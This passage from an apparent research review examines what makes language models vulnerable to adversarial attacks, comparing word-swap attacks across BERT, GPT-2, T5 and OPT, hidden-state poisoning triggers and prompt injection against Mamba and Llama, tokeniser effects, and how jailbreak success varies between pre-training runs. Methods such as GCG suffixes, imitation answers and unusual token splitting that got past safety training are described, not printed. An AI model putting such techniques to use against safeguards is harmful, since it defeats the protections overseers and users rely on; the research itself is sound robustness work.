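These rates don't measure how much two models' failures overlap. Franco's results suggest that weaknesses can differ even between models from the same company. Both Fable models gave in to close to 0% of requests about exploit development, ransomware and election interference, while Opus 4.8 gave in more often. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. But the attacking model wrote separate prompts for each target, so the models received the same requests in different prompts. Running one fixed set of prompts on several families and counting how often they fail on the same ones would measure the overlap directly.

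## Do architecture and pre-training objective affect robustness?

Architecture and objective probably affect robustness, but the published comparisons give no reliable estimate of how much. Most of them compare models that also differ in corpus, size and tokeniser, and their results conflict on which kind is more robust. The closest thing to a controlled test compares Pythia with a non-transformer trained on the same corpus, but Pythia does so badly on the task without an attack that an attack can hardly lower its score. The evidence on tokenisers is better controlled, but it concerns typing errors and similar changes rather than attacks.

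### Three pre-training objectives

A decoder such as Pythia learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training reduces

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

An encoder such as Google's BERT learns to fill in gaps. During training, a random set $M$ of positions is hidden, and the model predicts the missing tokens from all the others, on both sides:

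$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

Google's T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. Its developers replaced short spans of its training text with one placeholder each. The encoder reads the altered text in both directions, and the decoder writes out the missing spans. Given "The film was far too long", a decoder-only model might have to predict "long" from the first five words, an encoder-only model might have to restore "film", and T5 might have to restore "was far too".

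These objectives could leave classifiers with different weaknesses. A classifier built on a decoder usually takes its label from the last token's internal state, because only the last token has access to the whole text. An adversarial suffix is therefore added where the label is read. In an encoder, a token added anywhere can change the representation of every other token, so the position of an attack may matter less. Encoders and T5 were also pre-trained on corrupted text, which might help them when an attacker deletes or garbles a word. All of this is conjecture, and it would be hard to test by comparing BERT with GPT-2, because they differ in both objective and direction of attention.

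### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Small encoders and decoders are about equally easy to attack by swapping words. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2, a decoder, with the encoders BERT and RoBERTa in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned the models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, with 600 training examples per task. They then attacked them with TextFooler and A2T, which both replace words with near-synonyms. TextFooler finds the important words by deleting each word in turn, while A2T uses gradients.

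The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three tasks. The last column gives the relative change when the researchers first trained each model on 12,000 examples from one of the other tasks.

| Model | Parameters | TextFooler | A2T | Both attacks | Change after training on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 58.6% | 34.5% | 46.5% | +14% |
| BERT-large | 340M | 61.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% | +3% |
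| RoBERTa | 125M | 54.3% | 28.6% | 41.5% | +19% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 53.0% | 28.3% | 40.6% | +12% |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 57.8% | 30.0% | 43.9% | +12% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 53.8% | 27.2% | 40.5% | +13% |
| GPT-2 large | 762M | 56.9% | 31.6% | 44.2% | +1% |

In Turbal and colleagues' results table, the initial success rate rises with size in BERT, falls and then recovers in GPT-2, and ranges from 40.5% to 49.2% overall. This doesn't support what they write, which is that the rate fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa, rose with size in GPT-2, and stayed between 42% and 47%. Most of the changes with size are only a few points, which different random seeds might well produce.

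The pre-training objective doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in robustness. Among the models with about 350 million parameters, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium are almost equally robust, although RoBERTa-large was trained to fill in missing tokens and GPT-2 medium to predict the next one. BERT-large shares RoBERTa's objective and most of its architecture, but attacks on it succeed nearly 9 points more often. The choice of attack matters far more, since TextFooler's success rate is 24 to 28 points higher than A2T's on every model.

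In all three families, training on another task first usually made models easier to attack, though the effect was smallest on average for the largest model in each family. Even so, the attack success rate against RoBERTa-large on political bias rose by a third.

These rates depend on the task and the fine-tuning as well as the model. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded 92.8% of the time against an undefended BERT on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The same attack succeeded against BERT 58.6% of the time on Turbal and colleagues' tasks. This 34-point difference is several times the largest gap between model families in the table.

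### T5, OPT and LLaMA

The differences are much larger in an older comparison. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned T5, LLaMA and Meta's OPT, an older family of decoders, on five tasks. Its attack uses the gradient to find an influential word, collects replacements with similar vectors, and picks the one that moves the text furthest in the direction that raises the model's loss. It then repeats this on the altered text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

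| Model | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-2 (film reviews) | MRPC (same meaning?) | AGNews (news topic) | DBpedia (subject category) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 60M | 85 | 73 | 96 | 58 | 60 |
| T5 220M | 95 | 86 | 92 | 41 | 58 |
| T5 770M | 83 | 94 | 78 | 29 | 25 |
| T5 3B | 64 | 84 | 87 | 21 | 13 |
| T5 11B | 66 | 77 | 92 | 15 | 11 |
| OPT 125M | 23 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 28 |
| OPT 1.3B | 19 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 28 |
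| OPT 13B | 15 | 19 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 14 | 15 | 11 | 22 | 23 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

Larger T5 models are much more robust on the two topic tasks, but size has no consistent effect on the others. The 770-million-parameter T5 is the easiest T5 model to attack on SST-2 and the hardest on MRPC. Larger OPT models are generally harder to attack, though the largest is the easiest to attack on SST-2. The two LLaMA models are about equally robust, but their sizes differ only twofold, which is too little to show much about the effect of size.

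Yang and colleagues conclude that decoders resist synonym attacks better than encoder-decoders, and on the three tasks with two labels they do, by a very large margin. But T5, an encoder-decoder, is weak on film reviews and not on the topic tasks, where its largest version is harder to attack than the largest OPT or LLaMA. On DBpedia, attacks on it succeed about half as often as attacks on those two models.

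Some of the figures for the largest T5 are doubtful. Its IMDB row is identical to the row for Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions, in another table. That table gives the ordinary T5 a rate of 48%. Its AGNews rate should be 8%, according to the accuracies printed beside it. Neither correction would change the overall pattern.

The three families also differ in corpus, tokeniser and length of training, any of which could contribute to the gap. The attack may also contribute, because on IMDB it replaced 7–14% of the words for T5 but only 3–7% for OPT. The replacements also didn't always preserve the meaning. In one published example, "Fried pickles were good" became "Fried marinated were good".

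The output layer also affects measured robustness. When Yang and colleagues gave OPT a classification layer instead of having it answer in words, the attack success rate on IMDB rose from 23% to 32% for the smallest model but only from 15% to 16% for the largest. The gap between the smallest and largest models therefore about doubled, from 8 to 16 percentage points, although the pre-trained models were the same. Howe and colleagues' Pythia classifiers also have such a layer, so part of their size trend could depend on it.

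### Rankings that change with the task

On some tasks, encoders resist attacks better than decoders. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4 to rewrite code to fool models that identify its author. The attack succeeded 16–18% of the time against four encoders with 125 million parameters, 29% against DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and 57% against Code Llama. The two decoders are much larger than the encoders, and the number of attacked samples differed between models, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either. Still, it shows that the advantage Yang and colleagues attribute to decoders isn't universal.

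Ordinary noise produced the opposite ranking in *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which tests how well models detect events in Bangla news. Encoders scored higher on clean text but lost more when the text contained spelling or speech recognition errors. XLM-R large, a multilingual encoder, lost 11.4 points on average. Training on both clean and noisy text narrowed the gap considerably, so at least part of the encoders' weakness came from their fine-tuning data.

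### Models that would allow a fair test

Researchers can make a controlled comparison using Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders that Weller, Ricci and colleagues released in July 2025 with *Seq vs Seq* and modelled partly on Pythia. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair have the same layers, data and training schedule, and differ only in their training objective and in whether each token can draw on later ones.

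No adversarial test of these pairs appears to have been published. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by fine-tuning both members of each pair on IMDB and Spam, attacking them with the same suffixes and word swaps, and comparing success rates at each size. They would have to check accuracy on unattacked inputs, because Weller and colleagues found that the 400-million-parameter encoder beats the 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. If more of a decoder's correct answers were lucky guesses, that alone would make it look easier to attack.

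Comparing Ettin's paired models can't separate the effect of the pre-training objective from that of attention direction, because both differ within each pair. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) comes closer to separating them by comparing next-token and masked training in models of the same architecture and size, but it studies the quality of the learned representations rather than adversarial robustness.

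Some direct evidence suggests that changing the training objective can improve robustness. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) compares a baseline model with variants trained on altered objectives, and GCG succeeded less often against every variant. But some of the new objectives use the model's gradients, which GCG also relies on for its search. The variants might be more robust, or they might only have gradients that guide GCG's search poorly. Testing them with an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as BEAST, would help distinguish these explanations.

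### Mamba against Pythia

Mamba isn't a transformer. It is a state-space model, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a hidden state of fixed size. In simplified form, the state after token $t$ is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ represents the token, $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives and $B_t$ how much of the new token enters. Both depend on the token, so an attacker can look for tokens that make the model forget. If each of $L$ tokens shrinks the old state at least by a factor $\rho < 1$, at most $\rho^L$ of it remains. With $\rho = 0.3$, six tokens leave less than 0.1%. A transformer can still look back at the original words, whereas Mamba can't.

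*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, which have the same size and context window and were trained on the same corpus. The models read the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short trigger and six irrelevant abstracts, and answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The researchers wrote seven triggers by hand, in ordinary language. They also tested two stronger models: SmolLM3-3B, a transformer, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter model in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba and the rest use attention. The table shows the scores converted to accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

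| Model | Architecture | No trigger | Average with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 51.7% | 52.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 100% | 99.9% |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 100% | 99.9% |

Five of the seven triggers lowered Mamba's accuracy by a statistically significant 5 to 8 points. But the controlled comparison with Pythia fails because Pythia's 51.7% accuracy on about 480 questions is indistinguishable from guessing, so it had no measurable ability on the task for the triggers to reduce.

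Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to deal with this problem. It lost nothing, but it is instruction-tuned and the questions are trivially easy for it. Jamba, also instruction-tuned, lost nothing either, despite its Mamba blocks. Ability or instruction tuning could therefore explain the difference between Mamba and SmolLM3 just as well as architecture. The researchers know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, and they base their claim on the mechanism instead.

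Searches for better triggers partly support the mechanism. Triggers optimised to overwrite the state in Mamba's first block mostly did less damage than the handwritten ones. Triggers that produced unusually large values in a middle block worked better, so overwriting the first state isn't enough by itself. The handwritten triggers mostly didn't harm Mamba-2, a later version with a simpler update rule, but a targeted search found others that reduced its performance to chance. Mamba-2 therefore seems to share the weakness, though different triggers exploit it.

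The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a document to redirect the model to another task. The next table shows how often the injection succeeded on its own, after a passage imitating a finished answer, and after a combination of three kinds of trigger.

| Model | Injection alone | After an imitation answer | After the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 49.0% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
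| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% |

The middle column casts doubt on Le Mercier and colleagues' view that the last column shows a weakness specific to state-space models. They base this view on the combination raising the success rate most against Jamba and lowering it against the larger Llama. But the imitation answer, which accounted for most of the damage on Mamba, multiplied the success rate by almost the same factor against Llama 3.3 70B (1.46) as against Jamba (1.45). The combination does poorly against the larger Llama mainly because it includes an instruction to ignore the earlier text, and that instruction makes the injection fail.

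### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. An attacker might be able to choose tokens that reach poorly trained blocks, or to steer a harmful request away from the blocks that matter for refusing. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are both mixture-of-experts models, and in Xu and colleagues' tests they were on average about as easy to attack as Mistral 7B, a conventional model. They differ from Mistral 7B in nearly everything else too, so the similar results are probably a coincidence. A controlled test would need a conventional model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same data and post-training.

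Diffusion language models write by filling in masked positions over several steps, in no fixed order. This makes them sensitive to the number of masks, a weakness Pythia can't have because it doesn't use masks. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), models from the LLaDA family lost accuracy when researchers added extra mask tokens, even though those tokens carry no information. Fine-tuning the models to ignore the number of masks reduced this drop in accuracy by 38–49%. The researchers didn't choose the masks to cause errors, so the result doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, but it suggests that a suffix test designed for Pythia could miss the weaknesses of a different architecture.

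### The tokeniser as a cause

Tokenisers can affect robustness because a small change to the text may produce a very different sequence of tokens. If a tokeniser stores "doctor" as one token, a single typing error may split the word into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. With a tokeniser that works on bytes, the same error would change only one or two tokens.

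Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, isolated this effect by training 14 models of about 1 billion parameters that differ only in the tokeniser. The models had the same architecture, data mixture and number of training tokens, and tokens shared between vocabularies started with the same vectors. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, with variations such as spelling errors, missing accents, unusual keyboards and decorative characters. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

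| Tokeniser | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| TokenMonster (English only, 32,000 tokens) | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes, 259 tokens) | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (newer Mistral models) | 0.27 |

For the families considered here, the choice of tokeniser makes almost no difference on average, though Pythia's tokeniser wasn't among the 14 tested. The choice matters more for particular changes to the text. Decorative characters caused an average drop of 0.53, but only 0.11 with the tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model, because that tokeniser first converts them to plain characters.

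The figures from Altıntaş and colleagues don't fully support their claim that the tokeniser is the dominant influence on this kind of robustness, ahead of size. In models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the drop was 0.26 at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.22 at 7 billion. That difference of 0.04 is nearly as large as the range across the 13 tokenisers other than TokenMonster, from 0.22 to 0.27. TokenMonster falls outside that range, but its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

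These variations occur naturally, but an attacker would choose the most damaging one available. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who got past safety training by splitting text into tokens in unusual ways without changing its meaning. Researchers could run GCG on the TokSuite models to find out whether tokenisation explains any difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 under that attack.

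### Massive activations

Two architectures can have similar attack success rates but fail for different reasons. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that two changes to the input can harm a model's output equally while disrupting different parts of the network. A theory of why models resist attacks might therefore generalise better than a list of success rates. One such theory concerns massive activations, which are values inside a network, typically fewer than ten per representation, that grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

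Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these values protect a model from small changes. In a simple network, each neuron is either on or off, and the switch happens on a boundary. For a neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance from an internal representation $x$ to that boundary is

$$d = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

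For a neuron with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the representation $(1, 1)$ is 1.4 from the boundary, so a shift of length 2 can switch the neuron. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 60.8 and the same shift can't reach the boundary. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough value keeps a representation away from every boundary in the network if each neuron gives that value sufficient weight.

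The proof does not show that staying away from boundaries makes a network robust. The network is linear between boundaries, but a steep linear function can still turn a small shift into a different answer. The proof also omits attention and normalisation, which rescales representations, so a transformer may not gain the distance the formula predicts.

The researchers used Pythia's public checkpoints to follow the process during pre-training. They shifted the vectors that represent the input tokens by tiny amounts, chosen to make the model predict the wrong next token. In Pythia-1.4B, resistance to these shifts rose as the massive activations grew and fewer boundaries lay close to the data. Other Pythia sizes showed the same trend. But many things improve together during pre-training, so the timing alone can't establish a cause.

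They therefore set the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero. "Unchanged" in the table is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same under attack.

| Pythia-160M | Accuracy without attack | Unchanged under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Six largest activations set to zero | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Six random activations set to zero | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

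The results fit the theory, but the intervention also halved the model's accuracy, and a badly damaged model may change its predictions easily for reasons unrelated to the theory. A better control would be the same network damaged elsewhere until its accuracy also fell to 21%. The protection is also slight, because the attack changed more than 93% of the intact model's predictions.

Fahradyan and colleagues haven't tested whether massive activations are linked to robustness in other large language model families, and leave that to future work. They found massive activations on every token in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, as in Pythia, and the activations grow with model size in all three families. Llama 2 doesn't have them on every token. If the theory is right that next-token prediction needs this protection at each position, small shifts should disturb Llama 2 more easily than Pythia or Qwen2.5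 models of similar size.

It is also unclear whether the theory applies to text attacks. Replacing a token moves its vector much further than the small shifts in these experiments, so the representation may cross the boundaries anyway. Massive activations grow with model size in Qwen2.5, but Howe and colleagues found that its larger Spam classifiers were no harder to attack with GCG than its smaller ones, which gives some reason to doubt that the theory applies.

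## How much depends on the pre-training corpus, and how much on chance in training?

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends far more on chance in its pre-training run than on which of several common web corpora it was trained on. The corpus may matter more for how often jailbreaks work overall, but that estimate is very uncertain. Researchers can't separate the two influences using released families, because a family usually has one run per size on one corpus. Most of the evidence comes from a preprint that compares 150 small chat models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026).

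### 150 models from 25 data recipes

The base models come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a suite built to test how well small experiments predict which corpus will produce the best large model. It covers 25 data recipes, each a corpus defined by its sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. At the largest size, 1 billion parameters, the suite includes three full training runs per recipe, each on 100 billion tokens. The runs differ only in their seed, a number that determines the random initial weights and the order of the training text.

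Chang and colleagues post-trained all 75 base models with Tülu 3, an open procedure that starts with supervised fine-tuning, including examples of refusals, and continues with preference training (DPO). They did this twice for each base model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chat models.

Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses in total. Of the prompts, 1,212 came from HarmBench and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, another public collection. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, judged the responses. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that WildGuard doesn't label as refusals.

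### Correcting for sampling noise

If two models fail on the same prompts, their lists of 3,212 failure rates will be strongly correlated. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. A model with a 50% chance of failing on a prompt will typically fail 6 to 14 times out of 20. Even the measured rates of two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1.

Chang and colleagues remove this effect with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If $r$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, the corrected correlation is

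$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a model's reliability, the correlation to expect between two separate measurements of the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split the 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the resulting failure rates. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability for all 20 responses is

$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

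Twelve of the models, all from one recipe, had reliabilities of around 0.945. The measured correlation between models that shared a pre-training run was 0.930, or about 0.984 after dividing by 0.945 to correct for measurement error. Between models from different runs, it was 0.767, or about 0.811 after the same correction.

### Same data, different jailbreaks

The averages over all 25 recipes are almost the same as the values in that example. The last column of the table is $1-r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's failure rates that a straight-line fit to the other model's rates does not explain.

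| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data recipe | 0.984 | 3% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 34% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 39% |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. For every recipe, the correlation is highest within a run, lower between runs of the same recipe, and lowest between recipes. The drop from changing the run is always between 0.145 and 0.209.

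Models that share neither a training run nor a recipe still agree fairly well, because some jailbreaks are strong against every model and others are weak. Chang and colleagues removed this common part from the results on the HarmBench prompts, each of which combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. They estimated how strong each template was against each model and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both effects. On these prompts, the difference in agreement between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs therefore differ most in which combinations of template and request succeed.

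Switching to a model from another training run reduces an attacker's success less than these correlations might suggest. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts succeeded about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe, and about 8% less often on a model from another recipe. The drop is larger for the most reliable prompts, those that succeed at least 90% of the time. Of these, 75.0% are equally reliable against a second post-trained copy of the same run, 60.9% against another run of the same recipe, and 58.7% against a model from another recipe.

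### How often a model fails

The corpus seems to matter more when the measure is a model's average failure rate over all the prompts. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in this average among three sources.

| Source of variation in the average failure rate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pre-training run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

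The recipe appeared to matter more than the run, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be due to which recipes happened to be in the study. This result and the correlations, where the recipe hardly mattered, can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The table shows how, using invented failure rates in per cent for two runs on each of two recipes, A and B.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
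|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, first run | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Recipe A, second run | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Recipe B, first run | 70 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Recipe B, second run | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Both runs of recipe A average 50% and both runs of B average 40%, so the recipe completely determines the average. But the most effective prompt depends only on the run, since prompt 1 works best on both first runs and prompt 2 on both second runs. Two runs of the same recipe have a correlation of 0.8, only slightly above the average of 0.7 for models from different recipes. Lowering every rate in a row by 10 points would leave that row's correlations unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level.

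In the real data, the six-model averages are also close together, ranging from 24.6% for the most robust recipe to 34.7% for the least after a correction for the judge's errors. Testing one model per recipe is an unreliable way to rank recipes this close. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes this way, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the six-model averages.

The recipe leaves some trace in the pattern of failures. The researchers tried to identify the recipe of a model from a held-out run by comparing its failure rates with those of models from the other runs. They were right for 24 of 50 models, while guessing would get two right. Identifying the run was much easier. They matched each run's second post-trained copy to its first without error across 75 runs, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to get 98% right.

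### Training again from the same seed

Reusing a model's seed will not reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more with the same code, data and seed, then post-trained the new models in the usual way. Models from these three runs had an average corrected correlation of 0.844 with each other, which is much closer to the figure for different seeds on that recipe (0.814) than to the figure for copies of one run (0.985).

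Runs from the same seed diverge because of rounding. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. In short test runs from one seed, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step and by about 2% by step 100. At the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those from a different seed were.

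The small gain from reusing the seed, 0.844 against 0.814, may not hold generally. On harmless prompts, which models should not refuse, models with the same seed agreed slightly less than models with different seeds.

The researchers also tested the two things that a seed controls, the initial weights and the data order. They trained one run with the first model's initial weights and the second model's data order, and another with the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. But the comparison involves just four base models, and the standard errors on these differences were 0.04 to 0.05 when the researchers allowed for the choice of base models, so they could have missed a modest effect of either factor.

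### Smaller models, other safety data and human judges

The effect of the run also appears in smaller models. The table covers one recipe, DCLM-Baseline, at three sizes.

| Parameters | Same run | Same recipe, different run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The difference is smallest at 1 billion parameters, which might suggest that larger models depend less on chance. The smaller models could also be less alike because of differences in learning rate. Several of their runs continued well beyond the planned length, and Chang and colleagues used checkpoints from partway through, when the learning rate may have differed between runs.

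The result doesn't depend on Tülu 3's safety examples either. When the researchers replaced them with an equal number from other public collections and post-trained three of the base models again, the difference was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before.

The judge, WildGuard, is a more serious concern because it misses many refusals. It classified 52.8% of responses to the jailbreaks as failures, but Chang and colleagues put the true figure at about 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Such errors could distort the correlations as well as the averages. Two copies of one run often produce nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make them seem more alike than they are.

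Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced each one or how WildGuard had classified it. With only three responses per model and prompt, the measured correlations were much lower.

| Who judged the 1,200 responses | Same run | Same recipe, different run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.773 | 0.570 | 0.203 |
| The researchers | 0.635 | 0.479 | 0.156 |

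The difference remains under human labels, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard may still exaggerate it somewhat, but the sample is too small to show by how much. The proportional drop is similar, though, since changing the run lowers the correlation by 26% with WildGuard's labels and by 25% with the researchers' labels.

Chang and colleagues also found similar evidence by accident in a model outside *DataDecide*. To check their post-training, they tried to reproduce the chat version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting from the base weights named on the institute's model card. On all seven prompt collections, their model's refusal rate was within three percentage points of the official one's. But the correlation between the two models' failure rates on individual prompts was only 0.811 before correction, compared with 0.933 between two of the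 researchers' own copies. The institute had built its chat model from different weights, which comparing refusal rates alone would not have revealed. When the researchers started from the correct weights, the correlation rose to 0.949.

### The best attack changes from run to run

Red-teamers often want to know which attack works best on a model. Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 HarmBench templates by their average success against each model. The template that worked best against one model also worked best against the other in 67% of pairs when both were post-trained copies of the same run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs of the same recipe.

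A tiny difference can change which template ranks first, so the researchers also compared templates in pairs. The table shows how often a pair's order reversed on a second model.

| Lead on the first model | Second copy of the same run | Another run, same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percentage points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 percentage points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

Each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts, so some instability is expected. The small number of prompts can't explain most of the reversals, because copies of one run answered the same prompts and rarely reversed a lead. Published rankings of attacks on Llama, Mistral or Qwen2.5 models are usually based on one pre-training run of each model. If larger models behave like these, training the same model again would erase some of the leads in those rankings.

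### The corpora in the comparison

The 25 recipes do not include the Pile, Pythia's corpus. All of them come from five groups of source data: C4, FineWeb, Falcon, Dolma and DCLM. Most of this data is filtered web text. Dolma also includes code, mathematics and Reddit posts, which probably makes it the most similar to the Pile.

Some of the recipes are very similar. Ten belong to the DCLM group, and some of those differ only in how strictly a filter selects pages. In 76 of the 300 possible pairs, both recipes come from the same group, which could make the corpus seem less important than it is. A rough calculation suggests that this overlap isn't the main reason the corpus has a small effect. If recipes from the same group were effectively identical, their models would have a correlation of 0.811, and the remaining pairs would have to average about 0.768 to give the overall figure of 0.779.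 Changing to an unrelated recipe would then lower the correlation by 0.043, which is still only a quarter of the effect of changing the run.

Real model families differ more than these recipes do. Qwen2.5's corpus, for example, is 180 times as large as the 100 billion tokens used here. The small effect of the recipe therefore can't show that Pythia and Qwen2.5 would fail on the same prompts if only their corpora differed. But it suggests that some of their disagreement would also appear between two training runs of Pythia.

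The models also share one architecture, which uses Llama-style blocks, and none has more than 1 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with larger models would take far more computation. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours on H200s for each 1-billion-parameter rerun, and they cite a study in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s.

The study also fixed all its prompts in advance. GCG, which builds a new suffix for each model, might succeed equally often against two runs even if it found different suffixes. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a known jailbreak carries over than of how well a model withstands a determined attacker.

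### Checkpoints and seeds in Pythia

Chance in training also has a large effect on Pythia's robustness to GCG. In the 2024 version of their study, Howe and colleagues built classifiers from different checkpoints in the last tenth of pre-training (about 30 billion of the 300 billion tokens). They also varied the random starting weights of the new output layer. Both changes affected robustness considerably, but the choice of checkpoint mattered significantly more. The variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold change in model size.

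This is surprising, because the checkpoints come from a single run and share most of their training. Two separate runs could well differ more. An unlucky pre-training run could therefore explain why a larger Pythia model was easier to attack on Spam than a much smaller one. The steep IMDB trend is harder to dismiss as chance, because it spans a more than thousandfold range of model sizes.

Howe and colleagues' finding is about how often an attack succeeds, so the closest comparison in Chang and colleagues' study is the average failure rate, which usually differed by a few percentage points between runs. Safety training may make models more alike, since they all learn from the same examples of refusals. The Pythia classifiers had learned only from unattacked text, which doesn't determine how they respond to a string of odd tokens. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ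 in so many other ways.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pre-training runs to the original Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, all trained on Pythia's corpus. Performance on ordinary tasks, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Magnusson and colleagues found similar stability in their 1-billion-parameter models, where accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation between runs of at most about two percentage points.

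Stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable robustness, as the OLMo 2 accident suggests. Models from two training runs can answer ordinary questions equally well and still respond differently to inputs unlike anything in their training. *PolyPythias* did not measure resistance to attacks, but fine-tuning its models from all ten runs of each size on Spam and attacking them with GCG would show how much of the irregularity in Pythia's size trend is due to chance.

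### When only the last 1% of the data differs

A small part of the corpus can have a large effect if it comes at the end of pre-training and concerns harmful requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pre-training a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters in six separate branches. Each branch received a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. Because the researchers chose the text, the experiment tests the effect of data rather than chance.

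One branch was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The other four were each trained on one of differently filtered web pages, discussions of how AI should behave, mathematics or machine-written educational text. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

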